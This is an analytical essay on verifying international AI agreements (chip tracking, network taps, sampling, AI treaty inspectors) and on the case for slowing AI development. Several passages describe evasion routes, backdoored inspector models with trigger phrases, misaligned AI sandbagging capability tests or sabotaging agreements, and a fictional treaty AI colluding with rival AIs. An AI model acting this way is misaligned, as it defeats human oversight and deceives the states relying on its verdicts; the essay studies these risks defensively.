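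If the six layers were independent and each had an even chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it about 98% of the time. But several of them could fail for the same reason. A small, loyal team weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and probably makes it harder for informants to work too. Taps and sensors both depend on guards to prevent tampering. If whistleblowing, interviews and informants all succeed or fail together, and taps and sensors also succeed or fail as a pair, the six layers provide only three independent chances, and the figure drops to about 88%.

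The layers that states could use soonest are the ones whose strength is hardest to estimate. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology, but nobody can predict how likely an engineer is to report a secret project to a foreign government. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheater could probably evade the chip-based layers, the taps and the sensors until research on them makes substantial progress.

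### Open doors now or closed doors later

Scher and Thiergart similarly judged in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development. But they concluded that, given substantial political will, states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed them very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. If a chip's location cannot be verified remotely, an inspector can go and look at it. If power readings are not enough to distinguish training from other work, temporary access to the code would provide labelled examples to compare them with.

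Harack and colleagues consider a harder case, in which developers can spread training over small sites with little loss, algorithms may improve rapidly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that work. They rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after a few years of serious effort, and their summary uses five years as the benchmark. New features inside chips would take several years to design and spread, but separate devices might take only months of focused work because they are simpler and do not need the most advanced factories. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to verify even after five years.

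The two reports differ mainly in how much they expect states to reveal. Scher and Thiergart's proposal suits governments frightened enough to let foreign inspectors into their most sensitive buildings. Harack and colleagues describe what governments could have if they started building before the emergency and wanted to keep their secrets. Both reports rest on expert judgement rather than trials. Their agreement with Baker and colleagues is also weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be, because the field is small and the same people worked on more than one report. Aaron Scher contributed to the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, as did Miles Brundage, an author of the Baker report.

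### A design for states that distrust each other's computers

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft that Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has offered for other experts to correct, describes one way to check limits on AI computing without opening data centres to a rival state. The design separates recording the evidence from examining it. Very simple devices record all the time, while the more complicated examination covers only a small random sample.

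When a user sends a question to a chatbot, the question enters the data centre through a cable and the answer leaves the same way. A tap on the cable reads all the traffic and computes a "hash" of each block of data. A hash is a short string that anyone with the original data can also compute, but nobody can feasibly recover the data from the hash or find different data that would produce it. The tap sends only the hashes to the checking state. The owner of the data centre keeps the original data, and any later change to it can be detected because the altered data would no longer match the hashes.

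Later, the checking state picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The owner feeds that data into a sealed group of computers inside the same data centre, along with details of the model, software and settings that produced the answer. These computers hash the data again to confirm that it is the data that passed through the tap. Then they run the model on the user's question and compare the result with the recorded answer. They also check whether the agreement allows that model and use, and AI inspectors might help with this judgement. Only a minimal verdict leaves the sealed computers.

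This would be of little use if one side controlled the computers that produce the verdict. Cankaya therefore wants at least three separate sets of computers from different suppliers, with one trusted by the owner, one by the checking state and one by a third party. A verdict is released only if they agree. The only parts both sides must accept are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the tap sends out, so the owner can confirm that it contains only hashes.

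This elaborate distrust comes from the history of nuclear arms control. According to Cankaya, researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for checking warheads, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. AI chips are far more complex than those.

Re-running the work exactly is difficult because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and occasionally a word in the answer. If inspectors tolerate such differences, a cheater can hide information in them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that in the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips all serving users at full capacity could leak about 40 million bits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three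 days. The owner can fix this by recording details such as how many requests the chip processed together, so that the checking computers can repeat the arithmetic in the same order.

Information could also escape without the cable, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically hold such leaks below a few thousand bits a second, though not to zero. At 1,000 bits a second, the same model would take about 250 years to copy out. But the result of an experiment may be only a few bytes, such as which of two training methods worked better. The perimeter is therefore much better at keeping a secretly trained model inside than at stopping secret research. To stop such research, Cankaya and colleagues would add monitoring inside the data centre, including taps between servers and checks on how much computing took place.

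### What random checks can catch

Re-running everything would need about as much computing as the original work, so the design depends on sampling. Suppose inspectors recheck a share s of all workloads at random, and a violation consists of k workloads. Each one escapes with probability 1 − s, so all of them escape with probability (1 − s)^k. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^k

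Random checks are good at catching repeated cheating but poor at catching a single act. If 1% of workloads are rechecked, the chance of catching a violation that spans 300 workloads is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The chance falls to 63% for a violation spanning 100 workloads and to under 10% for one spanning ten.

Cankaya uses the same formula the other way round, with p as the share of all workloads that break the rules and n as the number of checks. If 1% of workloads are violations, 300 checks find at least one with 95% probability, and if 0.1% are, 3,000 checks do. The number of checks does not depend on the size of the data centre, so the method seems to take very little effort. But a violation with a fixed number of requests is a smaller share of the total in a larger data centre, and so is harder to find. Cankaya's example fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a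 day, so 3,000 random checks would have about a 1 in 19,000 chance of finding a violation of 300 requests. To reach 95%, inspectors would have to recheck 1% of all requests, or 170 million a day.

Negotiators therefore need to know what size of violation would be dangerous. Large-scale use of a forbidden model would probably involve many requests, so a few thousand checks might reveal it. But a few requests for help with one dangerous task would almost certainly go undetected.

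The formula holds only if every workload in the violation is recorded, the cheater cannot predict which ones inspectors will choose, and a recheck always detects a violation. A cheater would try to break one of these conditions. If it could keep 90% of the violation out of the record, only 30 workloads would remain to sample, and the chance of detection would fall from 95% to 26%. The chance would fall just as far if all 300 were recorded but a recheck detected a violation only one time in ten. A cheater might also pack the forbidden work into fewer, larger units, which lowers k. The design partly protects against these moves by using small units and having the tap hash everything before inspectors choose their sample. Guards and sensors have to deal with anything that avoids the tap.

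Bugs and faulty chips would also cause false alarms. If one recheck in a million failed for these reasons, 170 million checks a day would produce 170 of them. Treating each one as cheating would soon wreck the agreement, but a cheater could also pass off a real violation as a fault. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical errors and agree beforehand on a series of steps for investigating a mismatch, each revealing more than the last, but he does not say what those steps should be.

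Even a 95% chance of detection may not deter a state from cheating. Cankaya defends sampling by arguing that a state will not cheat if the chance of being caught, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain. That is plausible when the gain is a modest commercial advantage. But a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance might take the risk, especially if it doubted that the other side would respond strongly to a violation.

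### What exists in late 2026

The most recent experimental evidence is on the sensor layer. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering requests. A detector fitted only to these recordings of permitted activity was set to raise an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of model training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

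These results come from one chip running a small model, and the hidden training did not adapt to the detector. The false-alarm rate is very uncertain because the chip answered requests for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. If the overall rate held for 100,000 chips with a sensor on each, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A real data centre would also run many more kinds of work, and inspectors would have to record examples of each.

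The most serious weakness Kimpson found is that if the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors are making those recordings, the detector can learn to treat training as normal. It then fails to raise an alarm when it should, and its behaviour on permitted work does not reveal the fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the detector with training they arrange themselves, though a crude test would not expose every failure.

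Earlier experiments in 2026 used detectors that learned from examples of both training and permitted work. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp identified training with 97% accuracy from a chip's current, and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% with measurements from nine types of chip. Detection stayed high against most attempts to disguise training, but fell to 43% against one disguise that Rahman and Tajdari's detector had not learned.

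Network taps are ordinary commercial products. The stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to capture and timestamp its traffic in Frankfurt. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that removes many hidden signals from network traffic at high speed. When Cankaya and colleagues published their design, nobody had built a version that two hostile states could each check without trusting it. Cankaya's group says the design still needs testing and that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

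Cankaya has written a proof-of-concept program for re-running work exactly. It reproduces the arithmetic of a small open model but is not yet efficient. Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique that lets the owner prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data, might replace the sealed computers. Researchers have produced such a proof for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in 803 seconds on a single chip. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips producing these proofs for a day could show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of a fleet's requests broke the rules. Proofs for much larger models would take more computation, and reproducing the exact rounding inside such a proof is an unsolved problem.

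The sealed examination area, the trusted clusters and a neutral data centre like the one Harack and colleagues propose exist only as designs, as does a cheap way to block radio and power-line leaks at thousands of sites. None of these researchers reports testing the whole sequence in a working data centre, from recording the traffic to reaching a verdict both sides accept.

States could start tracking chips before the monitoring devices are ready. Koopmanschap and Barten note that once every new chip goes straight to a monitored site, inspectors need to search only for chips that already exist. They estimate that, even after more investigation, around a million chips would remain unaccounted for worldwide. Every year without tracking can add to that number, even if engineers could build the devices in a few months.

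## AI systems as treaty inspectors

Chip counts and network taps can show that a data centre ran the model it declared, but judging whether that model was safe to build means reading code, test results and plans that a state would not willingly show a rival. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says human inspectors at an AI company would check whether it runs authorised code, whether it carries out its tests and safeguards properly, and how seriously its staff take safety and security. A company could evade these checks by hiding code or by moving the work to an organisation that it hasn't registered as an AI developer. Even an honest state has a reason to keep inspectors out, because they could learn a new training method and take that knowledge home.

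An AI inspector could in principle read everything and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". Its operators could then erase it.

### The approval problem

This would matter most for what Carlsmith calls "greenlighting", deciding when a developer may take the next step. Within one country, the familiar procedure is for a company to send its safety case to a regulator that builds no AI, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes without making any. The regulator's staff see the company's secrets but don't work for its competitors.

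The United States and China have no neutral regulator above them. Suppose the US submits a safety case to an international agency before training its next system. If some of the agency's staff come from China, or might secretly work for it, American officials will assume that every method in the document will reach Chinese developers. Chinese officials would assume the same about American staff. A leak would also shorten any pause, because covert projects could use the leaked methods. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a leaked method that cut the requirement to a quarter would save a covert project about 16 months of algorithmic progress.

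States could avoid the problem by sharing all their methods, but the leading state would then lose its advantage even if the agreement later collapsed. They could also stop development with no procedure for restarting it, which Carlsmith thinks they are less likely to accept. Or one coalition could impose limits on its rivals and exclude them from approval decisions, but this would concentrate power. Carlsmith mentions AI-assisted evaluation as another possible solution but does not say how it would work.

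### Inside the sealed facility

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes a general design. Its simplest example is a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt, the kind of number each may enter, and the only two answers the model may give, "first" and "second". The model answers and keeps no memory of the numbers. Cryptography can already solve this puzzle, because comparing two numbers is an exact calculation. But nobody can write "Does this evidence show that the system is safe to train?" as an exact calculation, so answering it requires something that understands language.

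Applied to a safety case, the procedure would have four steps:

1. The two states agree on a model, its instructions, the treaty rule it will apply and the answers it may give. Scher and Thiergart suggest that states could build such an "evaluations bot" jointly.
2. They load the model onto computers in a sealed facility and compare its hash with that of the agreed version, to make sure nobody has swapped it.
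3. The applicant enters its safety case, code and test results. The inspector could also experiment on the new system directly, including retraining it to bring out hidden abilities, which a state would hardly let a foreign expert do.
4. The facility releases the verdict, and the operators cut the power and wipe the memory.

A yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit of information. But a rival that could ask a thousand questions of its choice, such as whether the training method uses a particular technique, might learn a thousand bits. The states would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance.

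An applicant told only "not compliant" doesn't know what to fix. But if the facility privately explains its verdict, the applicant may learn how to word a bad case so that it passes. Unlimited resubmission is dangerous even if the facility gives no reasons. If an inspector wrongly passes an unsafe case 5% of the time, and its errors are independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one approval.

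Duddu and He (2026) describe a small prototype of a sealed model in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They ran open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip, using security features that stop the computer's owner from reading its memory. The hardware signs a record of which model ran, on which input and with what result. A cleverly worded question can still make a sealed model repeat secrets in its answer, so Duddu and He trained the models to resist such questions and added another model that checks each answer and rewrites any that reveals a secret. They also made every answer take the same time to produce, because the delay can reveal an answer's length.

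They report negligible leakage and a loss of less than six percentage points on general tests. But the tasks, such as answering reading-comprehension questions, were much easier than judging a safety case. The prototype also does not address attacks that extract secrets through the hardware's physical behaviour. Everyone has to trust Intel and Nvidia too, and China has little reason to trust two American companies. Using several sets of computers from different suppliers, as Cankaya proposes for rechecking workloads, would reduce the dependence on any one supplier. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a stricter version in which the model is built into its own chip, and the parties X-ray the chip to compare it with the blueprints.

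Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler inspector that might be ready sooner. One state writes a classifier, and the other runs it on all inputs and outputs of its models. The classifier reports only "permitted" or "not permitted", and a multinational committee examines the flagged cases on computers with no outside connection. They estimated in 2024 that this system would take one or two years to develop and add less than 10% to the cost of running the models. Like random sampling, it could miss many individual violations and still catch sustained cheating. They estimated that the broader idea, an AI that works with secret information and releases only a harmless result, would take one to four years, and rated its feasibility "medium".

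Neither kind of inspector can judge evidence it doesn't receive. The states would still need to confirm that the applicant ran the experiments in its safety case, perhaps by repeating some of them, and that the system it later uses is the one the inspector examined. The inspector would also need a good standard to apply. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing AI systems is at an early stage, so an inspector could follow its instructions perfectly and still approve a dangerous system.

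### Precedents from nuclear arms control

In 2025 researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy described an AI system for telling real nuclear warheads from decoys. According to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector*, they simulated millions of weapon components, some containing weapons-grade uranium and others lead or less enriched material, and trained a neural network to tell the two groups apart by their neutron patterns. During an inspection, a polythene wall with 400 holes would stand between the warhead and the detector. The wall scrambles the signal enough to hide the warhead's shape but lets through evidence that the warhead can sustain a chain reaction.

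The two sides would write, train and check the software together, then seal it before the inspection. An AI treaty would need a very similar arrangement. The Chinese team presents it as an improvement on older "information barriers", electronic systems that also show only yes or no but are complex enough to hide a back door. But a neural network is also complex, and a joint team could overlook a back door in it too.

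The Star reports "extremely high accuracy" without giving a figure. The project has cleared only the first of three hurdles, training and testing the system. The remaining two are convincing Chinese military leaders that no secrets will leak and persuading other countries to give up their existing methods.

The team says several rounds of randomised checks can reduce the chance of deception almost to zero. For example, if each round gave a decoy an even chance of passing, only about one in a thousand would survive ten rounds. A safety inspector would gain much less from repetition, because if it misunderstands an argument once, it will probably misunderstand it again.

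*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a smaller role for AI in a plan to keep limits on American and Russian nuclear forces without the site visits that Russia opposed. The plan was meant to follow the New START treaty, which was due to expire in February 2026. Radar satellites would watch air bases in all weather, and an algorithm would find, classify and count the bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct sharper optical satellites to read codes painted on the aircraft, and human inspectors would compare the codes with each side's declarations.

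Radar pictures of a Russian air base illustrate the image analysis, but the full arrangement is only a proposal. Satellites could also count the warhead-carrying vehicles on a missile if the host uncovered them, but they could not tell real warheads from decoys. There is better evidence that remote monitoring can catch large violations. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US government still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the treaty's limits.

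The satellite system is easier to trust because a person can look at the same picture and correct the algorithm. Nobody from the rival state could check an AI's reading of a sealed safety case this way. The Chinese system handles secrets, but it answers a narrow question about physics, and its designers can test it on known examples. An inspector for AI development would have to answer a much vaguer question about secret evidence, and neither precedent shows that this is possible.

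### Whose inspector?

States have usually preferred to send their own inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines how common this was, using the Alva Myrdal Centre's database of 99 verification mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, 95% of the mechanisms use the parties' own inspectors. In multilateral treaties, 47.4% use inspectors from an institution, either an existing one or one created by the treaty.

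Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, give a fuller breakdown of the same data:

| Who inspects | Bilateral mechanisms | Multilateral mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 95% | 53% |
| A body that the treaty creates | } 5% for both kinds of body | 26% |
| An existing outside body | | 21% |

Even multilateral agreements use mutual inspection slightly more often than they use institutions. The percentages are shares of mechanisms, so a treaty with many mechanisms counts for more than a treaty with one. They also reflect what states agreed to rather than what worked. Institutions do seem to have a particular role in disputes. They carry out 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenging a suspected violation, but only about a fifth of all mechanisms.

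For a deal between the US and China, this history supports using two AI inspectors, one from each side, in the same sealed facility. Each state could then rely on a model it had trained itself. But the inspectors may disagree. If both must approve, a state can block its rival's development by building an inspector that always refuses. If one approval is enough, a state can build an inspector that approves all of its own development. A jointly built inspector avoids these disagreements but requires both sides to trust the same model.

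In a treaty with dozens of member states, separate inspectors for every pair of states would be unmanageable, so it makes more sense for one agency to run a single agreed model. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. They propose a new organisation that would monitor computing continuously and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments have tended not to accuse violators that have powerful allies.

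AI could ease one of an inspection agency's staffing problems. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so the agency would struggle to keep people who understand the newest systems. But the technology changes so fast that the agency would have to keep replacing its AI inspector, and its members would have to agree on each replacement.

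The agency need not give its AI any power to punish. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance but leaves enforcement to states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council. An AI inspector could work the same way, with people investigating when it reports "not compliant".

### Hidden loyalty and deception

Comparing hashes proves that both states have the same model, but not that its verdicts can be trusted. An engineer on a joint team could train in a back door so that a certain phrase in the safety case always produced the verdict "compliant". The other side could test the inspector on thousands of known violations and miss the back door because none of the tests contained the phrase.

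One remedy is to let both states study the model for as long as they like, although Shumailov and colleagues note that access to a model also makes it easier to construct inputs that fool it. A state with its own copy could privately test millions of versions of a misleading safety case and submit the one that passed. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would hide their classifier from the state that runs it, but that state would then have to accept a foreign program it cannot read. Limiting what the program can send out protects the host state's secrets but does not ensure that the program's verdict is fair.

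This problem is worse when the system under inspection is more capable. The states need time to build, test and agree on an inspector, so the inspector will usually be older than the AI it examines. The new AI may also have helped to write the safety case. If it is misaligned, it could deliberately perform badly in tests of dangerous abilities, or produce an argument with a flaw that neither the inspector nor the developer's staff can find. Even an honest applicant state could therefore submit a false case.

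Scher and Thiergart expect their verification methods to generally fail against superintelligence, and they warn that a misaligned AI protecting an agreement might sabotage it. Using a more capable AI as the inspector reduces the risk that verification fails but increases the risk of sabotage.

### Consensus-1

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from 2025, contains a treaty AI that fails in this second way. In one of its endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned. After an arms race, the two governments let these AIs design a common successor, Consensus-1, to enforce a peace treaty. People on both sides believe it will serve them, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' aims.

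Most of the safeguards in the sealed-facility design would not have helped. The hashes would have matched, because both countries had the agreed model, and secure hardware would only have protected that model from tampering. The failure came earlier, when people took the advice of AIs they could not evaluate and approved a model they could not evaluate either. Rivalry between states is normally a useful check, because each looks for signs that the inspector favours the other. This inspector favoured neither, and both governments were relying on AI advisers with the same reason to hide the problem.

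Consensus-1 also had far more power than an inspector needs. A model that reads one file, gives one of two answers and loses its memory has much less opportunity to act on bad aims than one that enforces a treaty across two countries. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) also includes Consensus-1, in a scenario where three American companies are only a month apart in a race. In a comment on the project's blog, one reader objected to treating Consensus-1 as an impartial arbiter and called the idea that humans would remain in charge an illusion.

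The story suggests that states would do better to choose an inspector model while their own experts can still test it thoroughly, though a story cannot show how likely such a failure is. They would also do better to start the model on questions whose answers they can check, such as whether a log contains an undeclared training run. By the time they need help judging a superintelligence's safety case, they may have no inspector that is both capable enough to do it and weak enough to trust.

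## Slowing AI development on purpose

It takes time to train treaty inspectors and build monitoring hardware and forecasting tools, and governments need more time to agree on how to use them. Slowing AI development protects people by letting that work finish before the dangerous systems arrive. A delay does little by itself. If developers wait a year and nobody uses it to strengthen defences, improve verification or study alignment, they will face the same dangers a year later, probably with more chips in the world.

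For this reason Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about the subject in a personal capacity, prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of capability to a single pause after which the race resumes. A developer would have to meet a safety standard before each step, and the standard could change if, for example, developers outside the scheme were catching up. He also wants governments to prepare ways to slow development before they know whether they will need them, which he calls "building the brakes".

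### One developer or several

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to slow down, starting tomorrow, without a treaty or anyone's permission. But it can delay only as long as the lead lasts. A four-month lead over its closest rival allows a delay of four months, or perhaps less if the rival speeds up.

A developer can also drop out of the race and accept falling behind. It might do this because it thinks the next step is too dangerous, because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity even if someone else will, or because it hopes to ease the pressure on others. It could keep publishing safety research. But the developers still racing would remain dangerous, which is the main reason to want several to slow down together, by agreement or because a government makes them.

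Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about national regulation, at least compared with treaties. Governments already demand detailed safety cases for nuclear power and commercial flight, and he thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to meet a standard at least as high. But national rules do not bind careless companies abroad.

How much time each kind of slowdown might provide is the subject of a well-known set of scenarios from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ordered them by how much political will they need:

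| Plan | What happens | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | States make a strong international agreement and slow down together | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead and spends it on safety | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company burns its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company works on safety with little support | Almost none |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under a fifth scenario, Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports his tentative figure for Plan D as about 45%. The essay describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place.

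The essay uses these figures to argue for concentrating on political will, but Greenblatt himself concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D. The same estimates can support both conclusions, because the best use of effort also depends on how likely each plan is and how easily people can change that likelihood. Moving the world from Plan D to Plan A would remove 38 percentage points of risk, so a campaign that made this shift 1 percentage point more likely would lower expected risk by 0.38 points. A technical project that cut the risk under Plan D from 45% to 44% would lower expected risk by more than the campaign if Plan D is more than 38% likely.

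The gap between 45% and 7% can't be attributed to ten years of delay alone, because a world that could agree on Plan A would probably also have more careful companies and more competent regulators. Both figures are also one researcher's judgements, which nobody can check against past cases.

### Why restraint can be the selfish choice

Carlsmith gives an example in which competition over superintelligence is not a prisoner's dilemma, though people often describe it as one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

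Two countries could each build superintelligence. Country A thinks that if it builds first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise it leads the world. If country B builds first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise B leads. If neither rushes, the eventual risk falls to 10% and the two share influence over the result.

Suppose country A values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, and a shared world at y, a number between 0 and 1. If country B holds back, A can expect 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from rushing and 0.9y from holding back too. Holding back is better for A when 0.9y is greater than 0.5, which means y is greater than about 0.56. A therefore has reason to hold back even without a treaty or concern for B's welfare, as long as it values a shared world more than about 56% as much as one it leads.

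The full game needs two further assumptions, which are invented here for illustration. Suppose A values a world led by B at 0.2 and a shared world at 0.6, and that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Country A's expected results are then:

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| **A rushes** | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Country A should hold back if country B does, and rush if B rushes. If B reasons the same way, there are two stable outcomes: both hold back or both rush. Neither country wants to depart from either outcome on its own. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A government that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too, and its preparations give the rival the same reason.

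The table also shows why a stag hunt is only moderately good news. By holding back, country A gains just 0.04 if B does the same, but loses 0.21 if B rushes. A should therefore hold back only if it is more than 84% confident that B will. If A valued the shared world at 0.8 instead of 0.6, that threshold would fall to 49%. Negotiators can use inspections to raise each side's confidence that the other is complying, and can make the shared world worth more by dividing its benefits fairly.

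If y falls below 0.56, the example becomes a prisoner's dilemma, since A would rush even if it were sure that B was holding back. Below about 0.32, A would prefer a race to mutual restraint. The reasoning also fails when one side doesn't believe in the danger. Suppose B's leaders think rushing carries a 5% risk of extinction and mutual restraint a 1% risk. They will hold back only if a shared world is worth at least 96% as much to them as one they lead. Adding countries also makes trust harder. With four rivals, each independently 95% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do so is 81%, below the 84% in the example.

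In a more hopeful variant, two rushed projects are more dangerous than one because either might fail. If the extra danger is large enough, A should hold back even when B is rushing. On the invented numbers, the risk of extinction in a two-way race would have to exceed about 87%, so only governments that are already very worried would have this reason to hold back.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) also conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". They start from the assumptions behind the case for racing, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. If so, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project finished. An AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state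 that built it if that state lost control. And a decisive advantage requires capabilities to grow extremely fast, which is when loss of control seems most likely.

This is a good reply to someone who holds those assumptions, but it is less persuasive to a government racing for economic growth or a modest military edge. Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, which would make an agreement easier to check. Experience in 2026 suggests otherwise, since OpenAI's most dangerous model that year was also a commercial product.

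### How long to wait

While AI development is delayed, people go on dying of other causes and civilisation stays exposed to other disasters. Another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the risk from everything else during that year. Carlsmith puts this background risk at 0.75% a year for an individual, based on about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people, and at 0.1% a year for an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence would remove those risks, a delay only has to cut AI risk by about 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year to be worthwhile. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily achieve that.

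Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to wide attention, makes the case for shorter delays. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a risky operation. If people have 40 years left on average, and safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing, then launching it immediately with a risk x of killing everyone increases life expectancy when

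(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Under the formula, launching now is better than never launching for any risk below about 97%. When people can also wait for safer systems, Bostrom's model usually favours some delay, typically less than ten years. The best delay is shorter when safety progress is very fast, because the danger soon falls, and when it is very slow, because there is little to wait for. If the risk is extremely high and never falls, the best choice is not to launch.

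How long a slowdown is worthwhile depends heavily on the background risk from other sources. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk from AI starts at 20% and safety research removes a fifth of what remains each year. The risk from AI falls by 4 percentage points in the first year, 3.2 in the second, and less each year after that. Another year of delay stops being worthwhile when the background risk it adds exceeds the AI risk it removes.

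| Background risk | Yearly rate | Best wait | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual death, Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 3 years | 10.2% |
| Individual death, Carlsmith's rate | 0.75% | 8 years | 3.4% |
| Existential catastrophe without AI | 0.1% | 17 years | 0.5% |

(Strictly, someone who dies during the delay loses only the chance of a good outcome, so the background risk should count for a little less. The correction does not change the waits in the table.)

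Bostrom gets an annual death rate of 2.5% by dividing one by the 40 years of life an average person has left. Carlsmith thinks this rate is too high by enough to matter, and for a short delay he seems to be right. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The 2.5% rate averages in the old age that most people have yet to reach, so it overstates the deaths during a delay of a few years by a factor of about three.

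The larger disagreement is about whom to count. Carlsmith calls it a "morally glaring omission" to ignore future people when the whole human future is at risk, and counting them moves the decision towards the bottom row of the table. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic feared that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse its viewpoint all things considered, but that it might be part of a more complex ethical view. Haggstrom still classed the paper as accelerationist in *Full speed ahead* and found that position abhorrent. The label fits only part of Bostrom's advice, because he also recommends a pause near the end of development.

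Among people now alive, those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. But if weaker AI produced good treatments for ageing, everyone could wait longer.

The break-even rule counts against demanding near-certainty. If the risk from AI is already down to 1%, delay can reduce it by at most one percentage point, which at Carlsmith's rate for individuals justifies waiting little more than a year. Carlsmith criticises some advocates of restraint for setting absolute standards, such as a formal proof of safety, without asking how fast the risk is falling. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that even for humanity as a whole, a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. It also warns that selfish developers should be willing to accept larger gambles than humanity would, so better safety techniques might lead them to launch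 sooner and leave the overall risk no lower.

### Slowing now or later

Bostrom gives a further reason for saving a limited delay for Carlsmith's sweet spot, when AI is very useful but cannot yet take over. Once safety researchers have a very capable system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work, instead of guessing what such systems will be like. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. He recommends that developers reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The length of the pause would depend on test results, with an earlier launch if the system keeps passing and a later one if it keeps failing.

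Suppose there is only enough political support for one year of delay. If a year of research now would cut the risk by 2 percentage points, but the first year with the real system would cut it by 8, pausing now would achieve only a quarter of the possible reduction. Bostrom also worries that people will see an early pause as pointless and refuse a later one. Even a failed call for a pause could make people less willing to accept a later one, because those who warned of a catastrophe lose credibility if none follows.

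There are also good arguments against leaving a pause until later. The world may be more dangerous by then. Carlsmith notes that AI could spread the ability to make biological weapons faster than defences improve, so a year of waiting would do more harm then than it does today. A company that has never practised stopping a training run may also not know how to do it quickly.

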